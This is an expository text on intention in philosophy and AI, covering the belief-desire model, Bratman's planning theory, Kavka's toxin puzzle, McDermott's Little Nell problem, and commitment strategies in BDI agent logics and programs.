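A defender of the belief-desire model can say that the man who eats the sweet wanted it more than he wanted to follow his rule. The same goes for Mr Smith's wine, and for Ann's beer if her desires can change during dinner. Emily's desire to leave was stronger than her judgement suggested. On this view, each person acted on the stronger desire, and the mistake was to assume that a person's judgement of what is best reveals which desire is stronger.

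But as with the woman's ranking of the train and the coach, the only evidence that Smith wanted the wine more may be that he drank it. P1 is then compatible with anything he could have done. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare made a similar argument about judgement. He held that if a person does one thing when he could have done another, he did not genuinely judge the other to be better. If he says that he did, either he was psychologically unable to act on the judgement or he was only repeating what other people think he ought to do. Hare accepted that this made it true by definition that "everyone always does what he thinks he ought to" when he is able. No observation could then count against the claim, and nobody could use it to predict whether the man would eat the sweet.

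The explanation has real content if the strength of a desire can be estimated without waiting for the act. One proposal, associated with the psychiatrist George Ainslie, is that the pull of a reward depends on how soon it is available, roughly according to the formula

pull = size ÷ (1 + delay)

Suppose Ann's second beer has a size of 4, her evening with a book has a size of 10, and the book comes two hours after the beer. Three hours before the beer, its pull is 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the book's is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, so she plans to read. When the beer is in front of her, its pull is 4 and the book's is 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, so she drinks. With these numbers, her preference changes about twenty minutes before the beer is due. If she still prefers the book five minutes before, and wavers only after tasting the first beer, then the formula or the numbers are wrong. The bare claim that she "wanted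 it more" can't be tested this way, because it fits whatever she does.

A stronger desire is a poor explanation of the missed screening appointments. If a woman did not book only because she had a stronger desire to do whatever she did instead each morning, asking her when and where she would phone should have made little difference, unless writing down the answer changed what she wanted most.

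## The video game and the toxin: intention as a state distinct from desire

The women who wrote down when and where they would book a screening had decided in advance what to do on a particular morning. The belief-desire model has no obvious place for such a decision, because it explains what a person does directly by what she wants and believes.

Michael Bratman thinks the model leaves out a third kind of state, intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes people as "planning creatures" who often settle what they will do long before they do it, and he developed this into a full theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987). In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) illustrate the theory with someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring. At first the plan is partial, with no dates, train or hotel, and the traveller fills these in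 over the following months. She doesn't ask every week whether she still wants to go. She would never have time to keep working out the best course of action from all her beliefs and desires, so her intention has to resist reconsideration, a property Bratman calls inertia.

Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires do not. Bratman could rationally want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. He calls this requirement "strong consistency", which means that it must be possible to carry out all of one's intentions together in a world where one's beliefs are true. The reason is practical, since an inconsistent plan can't coordinate anything.

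### Two targets and one prize

Bratman argues against the "Simple View", which holds that whoever does something intentionally must have intended to do it. His argument uses a video game example, which he builds up in three stages.

In the first stage, a player tries to guide a missile into a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. In the second stage, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2, and it still seems that he hit target 1 intentionally. In the third stage, the two games are linked. There is a reward for hitting either target, but if he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down. The player knows that he can't hit both.

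He may still do best to shoot at both. Suppose that he has a 30% chance with each target, and that his success with one does not depend on the other. If he plays only one game, his chance of a reward is 30%. If he plays both, it is the chance of hitting exactly one target, 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. (Playing both is better whenever his chance with each target is below one half.) So he plays both, and again he hits target 1. Bratman's argument then runs as follows:

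1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intends to hit target 1.
3. He is trying just as hard to hit target 2, so he intends to hit that one too.
4. He knows that he can't hit both, so his intentions are inconsistent and he is irrational.
5. But he is not irrational, so the Simple View is false.

On Bratman's account, the player intends something, perhaps to *try* to hit each target. While carrying out that intention, he can hit target 1 intentionally without intending to hit it.

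A defender of the Simple View could say that all the player does intentionally is hit *one of the two targets*, which he can intend without inconsistency. Bratman agrees that this would be right if the player had fired a single gun at two targets too close together to aim at separately. But the player steers each missile by watching its own target, and he stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit target 1.

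Another possible reply is that strong consistency applies only to plans for the future, not to what someone is doing now. Bratman finds this implausible, because we don't hold beliefs about the present to a lower standard of consistency than beliefs about the future. He also points out that the player may have already planned his session at the machines when he planned his day that morning.

The argument depends heavily on the consistency requirement, and someone more committed to the Simple View could give up that requirement instead. But they would still need to distinguish the player from a confused man who expects to hit both targets and has already promised both rewards to his friends. Both aims guide the player's hands, so hitting each target is one of his operative goals, but he can't base further plans on hitting either one.

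### The track, the sneakers and the school

Bratman gives intentions three roles, which are clearest in his example of a runner. She intends to get to the track by nine to run a marathon, and she expects the run to wear down her sneakers.

First, the runner's intention to race means she has to work out how to get to the track by nine, whereas she doesn't have to work out how to wear down her sneakers. Second, it rules out options that don't fit, such as meeting a friend across town at nine. Third, it leads her to check whether she is succeeding and adjust if she isn't. If the road is closed, she looks for another, but she doesn't check during the race that her soles are wearing out.

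In Bratman's view, the runner may still wear down her sneakers *intentionally*, especially if they are a family heirloom and she notices the wear. He suggests that we call actions intentional partly to hold people responsible for them, whereas we talk about what someone intends partly to explain and predict what she will do next.

The order of events in the first job may be too simple. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference paper that draws on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from the outcomes of their choices), disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. Ordinary choices raise a similar doubt, since someone may choose Paris over Rome only after looking up the trains, and so do much of her planning before she forms an intention to go.

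Bratman's best-known illustration of the difference between intending and foreseeing involves two bombers who both want to weaken Enemy (quoted at length in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*). Terror Bomber plans to terrorise the population by bombing a school and killing the children inside. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children. He has worried a great deal about their deaths but concluded that weakening Enemy outweighs them. Both men expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

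Suppose either man could also order a troop movement that would lead Enemy to evacuate the school. The three roles of an intention then show how the two men differ.

| Job of an intention | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a problem | works out when the school will be full | works out how to hit the plant |
| Screens out options | rejects the troop movement | is free to order the troop movement |
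| Tracks success | if the children survive, he has to try again | if the plant is destroyed, he has finished |

According to the traditional Catholic principle of double effect, the difference can also matter morally, because it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect that one may not cause as a means. Bratman is interested in the psychology, but Di Nucci points out in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that the case leaves open whether the two men have the same beliefs about what causes what. If they do, it is puzzling that Terror Bomber sets out to kill the children when he could bomb the plant. If only Terror Bomber thinks that the deaths will help to win the war, a defender of the belief-desire model can explain the whole table by this difference in belief.

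Strategic Bomber's decision also raises a puzzle. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, argues that a fully rational decision covers the costs the agent has weighed. He imagines a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview but treats not collecting the child as something he merely predicts, so he has not really settled what to do. By the same reasoning, Strategic Bomber's decision covers the deaths. If people intend whatever they decide to do, he intends to kill the children after all.

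Bratman therefore denies that people intend everything they decide to do. A decision ends deliberation, while an intention guides what the agent thinks and does afterwards. The deaths do not guide Strategic Bomber in this way. Rozeboom agrees, but complains that Bratman never explains why some parts of a decision become intentions and others do not.

### A million dollars for an intention

If an intention is a state of its own, somebody could offer a reward for having one. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay him a million dollars tomorrow morning if a reliable brain scanner shows that, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The man doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in his account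 hours before he is due to drink.

The man would gladly be ill for a day to become a millionaire, so the million seems easy to win. Suppose that the million has a utility of 1,000 for him and a day's illness has a utility of −10.

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended at midnight to drink | 990 | 1,000 |
| Did not intend to drink | −10 | 0 |

By the afternoon, nothing he does can move him from one row to the other. In either row he does better by 10 if he doesn't drink the toxin, so he won't. But he can work this out before midnight, and he can't settle on drinking the toxin while he is sure that he will have every reason not to. He also can't form the intention now and plan to change his mind in the morning, because someone who plans to change his mind does not intend to drink.

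The contract rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and keeps muttering that he will drink the toxin. He would drink it for a million dollars, yet he seems unable to collect a million that he could have without drinking it.

Kavka concludes that intentions are not inner commands, since the man could easily give himself a command at midnight. An intention has to rest on reasons for the *action*, and the million is a reason only for having the intention. Kavka argues that reasons for acting constrain what someone can intend, just as evidence constrains what he can believe, whatever he would like to believe. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons*, describes a stronger version of this explanation, in which the million is a "state-given" reason and such reasons are not real reasons for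 intending.

The puzzle is a problem for the view that an agent is a calculator that chooses the best available option. The best outcome in the table is worth 1,000, but the man can't reach it by calculating, because his calculation about tomorrow rules out the top row. The puzzle does not prove that intentions differ from desires, since a defender of the belief-desire model can say that the man fails because he has no desire that drinking would satisfy.

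### Should he drink it?

The philosopher David Gauthier thinks the man can collect the prize and should then drink the toxin. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once he has received help he has nothing to gain by returning it. His neighbour knows this and won't help him. If the first farmer could sincerely assure his neighbour that he would return the help, both would be better off.

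Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by their overall effects, including the assurances they make possible, rather than judge each action by its own consequences. On his view, it is rational to carry out a commitment if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because intending to drink it and then drinking it is worth 990, while making no commitment is worth nothing. Carrying out a failed threat usually does not pass. If someone threatens to do something that would hurt both himself and his neighbour, and the neighbour ignores him, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

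Gauthier offers a comparison to people who think it mad to drink the toxin. Suppose the man could have himself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube in his mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. If that would convince the billionaire, it would be worth a miserable night. Deciding to drink would be even less trouble, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. But the strapped man has no choice to make the next day. The man who has only decided to drink can still refuse, and the comparison gives him no reason to drink.

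MacIntosh (2022) argues that Gauthier's theory fails to make even assurances rational. He holds that a theory could consistently make them rational only if it required the agent to change his *aim* first, to one that carrying out the intention would serve. The man would have to come to want to drink the toxin, and the ordinary belief-desire model would then predict that he drinks it.

Bratman thinks that the man should not drink the toxin, and that a rational planner who sees this in advance can't form the intention to drink it. He then has to explain why Ann can rationally form and keep her resolution to stop at one beer at dinner, since she too can foresee a moment when she would rather do something else. According to Hinchman's *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman's answer depends on how each of them expects to feel afterwards. Ann expects to regret giving in and not to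 regret holding out, whereas the man expects to regret drinking the toxin and to be content if he leaves it alone.

Hinchman thinks this is broadly right but too simple. Any action can have unforeseen consequences that one regrets, so the agent needs to expect that she won't regret it as *irrational*. He also asks why a feeling at the end of the plan should affect whether she can form the intention now.

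Gauthier is right that people who would drink end up richer than people who wouldn't, if the scanner works. But this is an argument for being someone who would drink, and Bratman can accept it without agreeing that there is any point in drinking once the money has been paid. The difference may matter more to someone designing an agent than to an existing agent. Bratman conjectured that a theory that judges actions by generally useful policies, without the restrictions he would impose for humans, might suit the design of an artificial planner with limited resources.

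### Can a decision create a reason?

People often form intentions similar to the one in the puzzle. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, imagines offering someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks while he is away. Before the offer, mowing the lawn wasn't worth the person's effort, and they get the money as soon as they agree. Yet they can agree sincerely, and nobody would call them irrational for then mowing it because they intended to.

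The intention does not seem to have given him a reason to mow. If intentions created reasons, a woman who decided for no good reason to burn down her house would gain a reason to do it, and a reason to buy matches, just by deciding. Broome, in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, credits Bratman's 1987 book with this "bootstrapping" objection and thinks it decisive, since an end that someone adopts may be "pointless, stupid or harmful".

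The objection is difficult for Bratman because he also thinks that intentions affect what it is rational to do next. He answers that an intention provides what he calls a *framework reason*, which determines the questions an agent has to answer and the options she can consider. The reasons she weighs in choosing among those options still come from her desires and beliefs. Once the traveller has decided on Paris, she has to find a hotel there and can ignore the hotels in Rome, but her decision doesn't make Paris a better choice. Similarly, the woman with the matches has to work out how to start the fire, but her plan doesn't make starting it a good idea, and she can also get rid of the question by dropping the plan.

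Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether intending an end gives an agent a reason to take the means. Some hold that it always does. Others think it does only when the agent's other reasons leave more than one option open. Bratman and Broome rejected both positions as bootstrapping, though Bratman has since allowed that an intention can sometimes provide such a reason. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails.

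His original answer works well for the Paris and matches examples, but it doesn't fully explain the lawn example. A framework reason gives the man reason to find a time for mowing if he keeps his intention, but it doesn't explain why he should keep it when he already has the thirty dollars. The obvious explanation is that he promised someone who is relying on him. Kavka's contract excludes this kind of reason, which may be why intending to mow a lawn is so much easier than intending to drink a toxin.

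### Doing without a third state

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, rejects the idea that intention is a separate state and defends the view that it is a desire paired with a belief. He addresses the facts Bratman considered central, that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration and feed into further reasoning. A strong desire seems able to do all three. If someone badly wants to see Paris in spring and believes that she can, the desire may well last all winter, lead her to look for hotels and get her to board the train.

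It is harder to explain how someone chooses between options she likes equally well, such as the two coaches to London. Before the woman decides, she wants neither coach more than the other and believes that either would get her there. Then she picks the first coach, walks to its stop and tells her sister to meet it. She still rates the coaches equally, but she now treats them differently. Bratman can say that she has formed an intention. A defender of the desire-belief account could say that she takes the steps after her choice because she now believes she will be on the first coach and doesn't want her sister to wait in the wrong place. But she believes she will be on that coach only because she has decided to take it.

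Other philosophers avoid this problem by identifying the intention with the belief. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* (Ratoff 2023) develops the most extreme version of this view, in which intentions are predictions about what one will do and deciding is a way of working out what that is. It also treats desires as a kind of belief, so it has only one kind of mental state, while Bratman's theory has three.

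If an intention were simply a belief about what one will do, Strategic Bomber would intend to kill the children, because he is as certain as Terror Bomber that he will kill them. Ratoff replies that intentions are beliefs with a special kind of content, which a mere forecast lacks. But to match what the bombers do, this special belief would have to make Terror Bomber look for a time when the school is full, turn down the troop movement and fly back if the children survived. A state that did all this would do everything Bratman introduced intentions to do, whatever we called it.

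## The rescue of Little Nell: when a software agent should drop a goal

Little Nell is lying tied to the railway tracks and a train is approaching. Dudley, a problem-solving program, has a rule that if the train is going to hit her, he must remove her from the tracks. McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, used this scene to show how a program could cancel a rescue because it expected the rescue to succeed:

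1. Dudley infers that the train is going to hit Nell, so he has to act.
2. He finds a plan that will get him there in time, and records that he will carry it out.
3. It follows that the train will not hit Nell. A routine that keeps the database consistent therefore deletes the statement that it will.
4. That statement was the only justification for the plan, so the routine deletes the plan too.
5. Without the plan, Nell is in danger again.

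Depending on the details, the program may repeat these steps forever or stop halfway, having concluded that Nell is safe and nobody needs to do anything. McDermott thought that better programming would not help, because the fault lay in the logic. Dudley had to represent the fact that the train will hit Nell *unless* he saves her, which his logic could not express.

Any agent with intentions in Bratman's sense could run into this problem, because it relies on its intentions to make further plans. Thomason points out in *The Little Nell Problem* (2016) that someone who intends to spend August in London can plan an evening at the Globe Theatre only if she believes she will be there. Dudley is similarly entitled to believe that he will save Nell, but he is wrong to treat this belief as a reason to drop the goal.

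### A goal that persists

The best-known answer came in 1990 from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They built intention out of belief, goals and time, starting with a *persistent goal*, which an agent may give up only for certain reasons. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a version that includes a further reason q for having the goal p. Slightly simplified, it is:

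PGOAL(p, q) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(◇p) ∧ [GOAL(◇p) UNTIL (BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q))]

Here ◇p means that p is true now or will be later, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. The agent believes that p is not yet true and has the goal that it become true. She keeps this goal until she believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. Without q, she drops the goal only if she believes that p is true or never will be, and her commitment is "fanatical".

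Let p be "Nell is off the tracks". Once Dudley has a plan, he believes ◇p, that Nell will be off the tracks at some point. But he doesn't believe p while she is still lying there, so under the definition he can't drop the goal yet.

An intention is then a persistent goal of having done something knowingly:

INTEND(a, q) = PGOAL(DONE([BEL(DOING(a)) UNTIL DONE(a)]?; a), q)

The part before the question mark is a condition that must hold when the action a begins. The agent is committed to having done a while believing throughout that she was doing it. If Dudley trips over the rope and loosens the knot by accident, he has not done what he intended. He can stop anyway, because he was untying Nell only to free her. Here q is that he still has the goal of freeing her, which he drops once he sees that she is free.

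The computer scientist Munindar Singh found several faults in the theory, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) tried to repair them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. One fault is that, under the theory, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To have a persistent goal, an agent must believe the goal hasn't yet been achieved, but a lumberjack who has just swung his axe knows that he has just swung it. Creel and colleagues answer that he intends each stroke for its result, a deeper cut each time.

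A more serious fault is that an agent can be guaranteed to achieve her goal even if she never acts on it. This follows by logic alone if she keeps the goal until she believes she has achieved it, never comes to think it impossible, is never wrong about whether she has achieved it, and must eventually give up every goal. Creel and colleagues therefore add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever.

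### The patient who expects pain

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and is sure it will hurt. She doesn't intend the pain, just as Strategic Bomber doesn't intend the children's deaths. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) call the task of explaining this the "side effect" or "package deal" problem.

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the pain is one of her goals, because an agent's goals include whatever she believes is inevitable. But it need not be a *persistent* goal. Suppose she hears about a new anaesthetic and now thinks that the filling may or may not hurt. She hasn't felt the pain yet and still thinks she might, so she would have kept the goal if it were persistent. She no longer has it, which shows that she was never committed to the pain.

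Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, noticed that this works only if the patient at some point stops expecting fillings to hurt. If she never hears of an anaesthetic and always expects the pain, it meets every condition for a persistent goal. Whether she intends the pain now then depends on what she will learn later, which can't be right.

### Alex's beer

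Thomason thinks that Cohen and Levesque's agents hold on to their intentions for too long. Their basic definition releases an agent only when she has achieved her goal or thinks it impossible. He lists five other good grounds for dropping an intention:

- a new opportunity makes a competing goal preferable;
- new information removes the reason for wanting the goal;
- the agent could achieve it only by sacrificing something more important;
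- she loses a belief on which the intention depended;
- the goal will come about anyway.

He allows that a more stubborn agent may be suitable as a robot servant, which gets its main goals as commands.

Dudley's mistake involves the last item on the list. In Thomason's example, Alex thinks he will have no beer for the weekend and intends to buy some. When a friend says she will bring beer, he sensibly drops his intention. Dudley and Alex both believe that their goals will come about, but Dudley's goal still depends on his acting, since Nell will die if he stays at home, while Alex will have beer even if he does nothing.

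A persistent goal that depends on a further reason, q, can handle both cases, but only with the right q. If Dudley's reason is that the train is going to hit Nell, he stops believing it as soon as he has a plan, and the original problem returns. His reason has to be that the train will hit her unless he saves her. The definition allows this reason but doesn't require it.

Andrew Haas suggested in 1985 that Dudley should act because the train *might* hit Nell, a belief he can keep after making his plan. Thomason objects that Alex is right to stay at home even though his friend might forget the beer. Mere possibilities would also give people far too many reasons. A share price might rise or fall, so an investor would have equal reason to buy and to sell.

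Thomason returns to McDermott's "unless" and tries three ways of stating when an intention has become unnecessary.

| Drop the intention if the goal would still come about ... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| if you did nothing | Dudley's alternative to the rescue is cooking breakfast, which isn't doing nothing |
| if you didn't carry out this plan | Dudley has two good routes to the tracks, and would take the other one |
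| if you didn't carry out any plan for this goal | none of the above |

He adopts the last version and argues that a program could apply it with little extra work. If Dudley had planned to make breakfast, wash the dishes and read a novel, he would only have to check what would happen to Nell if he kept to that plan. Alternatively, the program could store its reasons for each belief about the future and check whether "Nell will be safe" depends on anything that Dudley intends to do.

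McDermott had sketched something similar in 1982. His program would keep descriptions of two sets of possible futures, one in which Dudley moves Nell and one in which he doesn't. Dudley expects to rescue her, but his task is still justified because the accident happens in the futures where he doesn't move her. If he learns that his colleague Dick Daring is about to free her, the accident no longer happens in those futures either, and Dudley drops the task.

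Thomason's rule also runs into a problem when either Dudley or Dick could save Nell. Suppose each promises to save her if the other doesn't, and they can't communicate afterwards. If each relies on the other's promise, neither goes. If each realises the other is relying on him, both go. If they reason one step further, both stay at home. Thomason doesn't count this against his rule, because common sense has no answer either.

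A joint commitment to saving Nell would have been safer than two conditional promises. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition, each team member has the persistent goal individually and can't drop it just because he suspects his partner has. If one discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible, he must try to tell the other. Dudley and Dick would both set out for the tracks, so one might make the trip unnecessarily, but they wouldn't leave Nell there. The definition assumes, however, that they can eventually communicate.

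### Branching futures

Rao and Georgeff made intention a basic notion alongside belief and goals, instead of defining it in terms of them. In their logic, time is a tree with a single past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Something is *inevitable* if it holds on every branch from the present, and *optional* if it holds on at least one.

An agent who is unsure of the facts has several trees. Dudley might have one in which the knots are loose and another in which they are tight. Rao and Georgeff compare this with an ordinary decision tree, in which some points are settled by chance and others by the agent's choice. Their logic represents the agent's uncertainty as differences between trees and the agent's choices as branches within each tree.

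The logic uses separate relations to pick out the trees that fit the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The agent believes whatever holds in all her belief trees, and her goals and intentions work in the same way. Each belief tree must have a corresponding goal tree, which may leave out some of its branches, and each goal tree must have a corresponding intention tree, which may leave out more. Dudley's belief trees include everything he could do this morning. His goal trees leave out the branches on which he stays at home, and his intention trees also leave out those on which he takes the longer road.

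The agent can also have a goal tree that matches nothing she believes possible. The dental patient could have one in which the filling doesn't hurt, although she is sure that it will. All her goal trees then contain the filling, but at least one doesn't contain the pain, so the pain is not a goal, however long she expects it. She can still use her belief about the pain when she plans, for example by bringing a strong painkiller.

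This is a better treatment of the dentist example than Cohen and Levesque's, but it only *allows* the patient not to intend the pain. It also makes her intend every logical truth, such as that it will either rain or not rain, because logical truths hold in all trees.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, Dudley can intend to save Nell without believing that he will save her, as long as he believes that saving her is an option. He can work out that he will succeed if he does what he intends and keeps the relevant beliefs, and that he may fail if he does something else. Rao and Georgeff conclude that the Nell problem does not arise.

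### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

The logic still needs a rule for how long an intention lasts. Rao and Georgeff call such a rule a commitment strategy, and they define three for an agent who intends that φ will inevitably come about.

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until ... | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | she believes φ | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | she believes φ, or no longer believes that φ is an option | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
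| Open-minded | she believes φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

If the train has already hit Nell, a blindly committed Dudley keeps trying to save her, while a single-minded Dudley stops. If Nell is instead an actress and the train is made of cardboard, a single-minded Dudley would still go onto the film set and untie her, because untying her is possible. An open-minded Dudley could give up the goal. He would still need something like Thomason's rule, though, because the open-minded strategy doesn't specify when to give up a goal.

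An agent can also mix strategies. Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such an agent can change its goals but doesn't reconsider a means after committing to it.

They regard a fanatical agent as a single-minded one whose beliefs are always true, but the two definitions differ when the agent is in doubt. A single-minded agent drops an intention once she is no longer sure that it is possible, while a fanatical agent keeps it until she is sure that it is impossible. Someone searching for survivors after an earthquake is in doubt most of the time, so the choice of definition could make a large difference.

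Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The proof depends on an axiom that no intention lasts forever, and they admit that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Singh found much the same fault in the earlier theory.

### A parcel for room 12

Programmers build BDI agents around a loop. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe its usual steps:

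1. Update beliefs from what the sensors report, removing any contradictions.
2. Generate options, given the current beliefs and intentions.
3. Filter the options, keeping those that are achievable and consistent with one another.
4. Commit to what remains by selecting plans.
5. Act, then start again.

In such a program, a belief is typically a database entry, and an intention is typically a plan that has started to run.

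Suppose a hospital gives a robot the goal of taking a parcel to room 12 by noon. The robot's sensors indicate that the parcel is on its tray. It generates the option of delivering the parcel, finds nothing that rules this out, selects a plan that uses the lift, and sets off. But at noon there is no parcel in room 12. The loop could have gone differently in at least five ways.

The robot may mistakenly believe that it has already delivered the parcel. If the parcel slid off in a corridor and the program treats an empty tray as proof of delivery, the robot will drop the goal. Even a blindly committed robot would do this, since all three strategies depend on what the agent believes. But dropping a goal is sensible if the robot really has achieved it by accident. In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on intention revision, Leask imagines a Mars rover that is backing up to a collection bin when its wheels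 slip and a rock falls in. It would be irrational for the rover to keep trying to deposit that rock.

The robot may believe that delivery is *impossible*, perhaps because the lift is broken and it can't climb stairs. A single-minded robot drops the goal, while a blindly committed one keeps it. Neither response is ideal if an engineer will repair the lift at eleven, because the robot could do something else until then. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems* sets out rules for suspending a goal and resuming it later. Leask's rover meets a permanent obstacle when a rock it meant to collect turns out to be the tip of an enormous boulder. The rover should abandon that intention, and perhaps the desire behind it.

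An *earlier intention* may get in the way. If the robot has already committed to taking blood samples to the laboratory by noon, and can't also deliver the parcel, the filter rejects the delivery. Delivering the parcel remains the robot's stated goal but never becomes its operative goal. Filtering saves the robot from reconsidering everything whenever a new job arrives, but favours whichever job came first. If the parcel contains a drug that a patient urgently needs, the robot should reconsider. Leask holds that an agent should abandon an intention, even one it has made progress on, if achieving something incompatible with that intention would be better.

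A plan may fail. For example, a robot delivering a parcel calls the lift, and the lift doesn't come. Rao and Georgeff's logic distinguishes between trying and failing and not trying, because they have different consequences. If the robot has another plan that uses a ramp, it can try that. Otherwise it may drop the whole intention, although somebody could still work out a way to deliver the parcel.

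McDermott suggested storing each plan with a proof that it works. In his example, a plan for painting a wall includes dipping the brush in the paint. This step fails if too little paint is left in the can. The program can then use the proof to identify the step's purpose, which was to get paint on the brush, and search for another way to do that, such as tilting the can.

Finally, a *norm may override the goal*. Suppose a fire alarm goes off and the hospital forbids robots to use the corridors until it stops. The robot still has the goal, and its plan was working. A model with only beliefs, desires and intentions has no explicit place for such a rule. A programmer could make the rule a condition of every plan, or use BOID, an extended architecture that adds obligations as a separate component.

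All these failures look alike to someone waiting in room 12, just as the walker's wet coat had several possible explanations. But in the first two cases and the fourth, the robot tried to deliver the parcel until a belief or a missing plan stopped it. Only the blood samples and the fire rule led it to do something else while delivery was still possible.

A programmer can tell these cases apart if the program keeps the right record. McDermott complained that NASL, his earlier problem solver, erased a task both when it was over and when there had never been such a task, so nobody could tell afterwards which had happened. He proposed that programs record what they did alongside what they were supposed to do. If a golfer aims at the hole and hits the ball into a pond, the record should link the intended shot to the one that replaced it.

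### Where the goals and plans come from

The hospital, not the robot, decided that parcels should go to room 12. The loop needs goals and a way to turn beliefs into options. In a traditional BDI program, people supply both, and usually the plans too. Agiollo and Omicini note that most BDI systems choose from existing plans instead of working out new ones. Rao and Georgeff chose to leave open how an agent forms intentions by deliberating, and concentrated on how long it keeps them.

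A BDI program's actions therefore depend on more than its beliefs and desires. Two robots with the same beliefs and goals could behave differently at the broken lift because one is single-minded and the other is blindly committed. Differences in their existing intentions or plan libraries could also lead them to act differently. With all of these as inputs, the program may well be a function that returns one action, but most of those inputs are neither beliefs nor desires.

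Leask writes that logics defining rational intention revision are hard to run, while practical programs run well but satisfy only some of the logics' requirements. GROVE is an attempt to close this gap. The model starts with the agent's goals and the available plans for each, and works out the orders in which the agent could carry out the plans' steps. It discards any combination the agent couldn't execute, ranks the rest by preference, and commits to the best. The rover could use this to decide whether a newly discovered rock is worth collecting, given the space in its container and the rocks it already means to fetch.

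This deals with the hospital robot's bias towards earlier jobs, but it brings back much of the calculation that intentions were supposed to avoid. The number of combinations grows very quickly as the agent takes on more goals. Leask therefore also offers a bounded version, which examines only a sample of the possible futures, and states conditions under which this version will still commit to a rational one.

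Machine learning can replace some of what programmers used to write by hand. Agiollo and Omicini survey systems that use it for beliefs, desires, intentions and actions, including some built on language models. A robot might learn from experience that the lift is always full at half past eleven, and take the ramp without anyone having written a rule about it. But Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers who rely on learned models increasingly ignore beliefs, desires and intentions altogether. If a single learned model chose every movement of the hospital robot, the robot might deliver more parcels. But when a parcel failed to arrive, there might be no database entry to show whether the robot had dropped the goal or never adopted it.

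## The Tileworld robot: how much commitment pays

Leask's Mars rover can rank possible futures slowly, because the rocks will still be there when it finishes. The hospital robot has less time, because while it works out the best order for its jobs, the lifts fill up and a nurse may collect the parcel herself. Its plan may be out of date by the time it finishes.

Expected utility theory, as the umbrella table presents it, takes the options as given and ignores the time needed to compare them. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that humans and robots are *resource-bounded*, meaning they can't do arbitrarily large computations in a fixed time. The longer they deliberate, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their assumptions. An agent that always recomputes the best action can therefore do worse than one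 that settles on a plan and carries it out.

### A filter and an override

In Bratman and colleagues' design, the agent applies two quick tests before weighing its options. A *compatibility filter* discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. An *override* picks out conflicting options that look important enough to consider anyway. The agent then weighs such an option against its existing intention, which it may still keep. The hospital robot had only the filter, and an override for urgent drugs would have made it reconsider the parcel it turned down.

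Both tests must take much less computation than deliberation, or they would be pointless. A filter that uses so little computation may make mistakes, such as blocking an option that the agent could have fitted into its plans.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent *cautious* when a conflicting option makes it reconsider, and *bold* when it carries on regardless. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube in a broken computer display and brings a new one along.

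| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, repair is only slightly better and the decision took too long |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, the thinking changed nothing |
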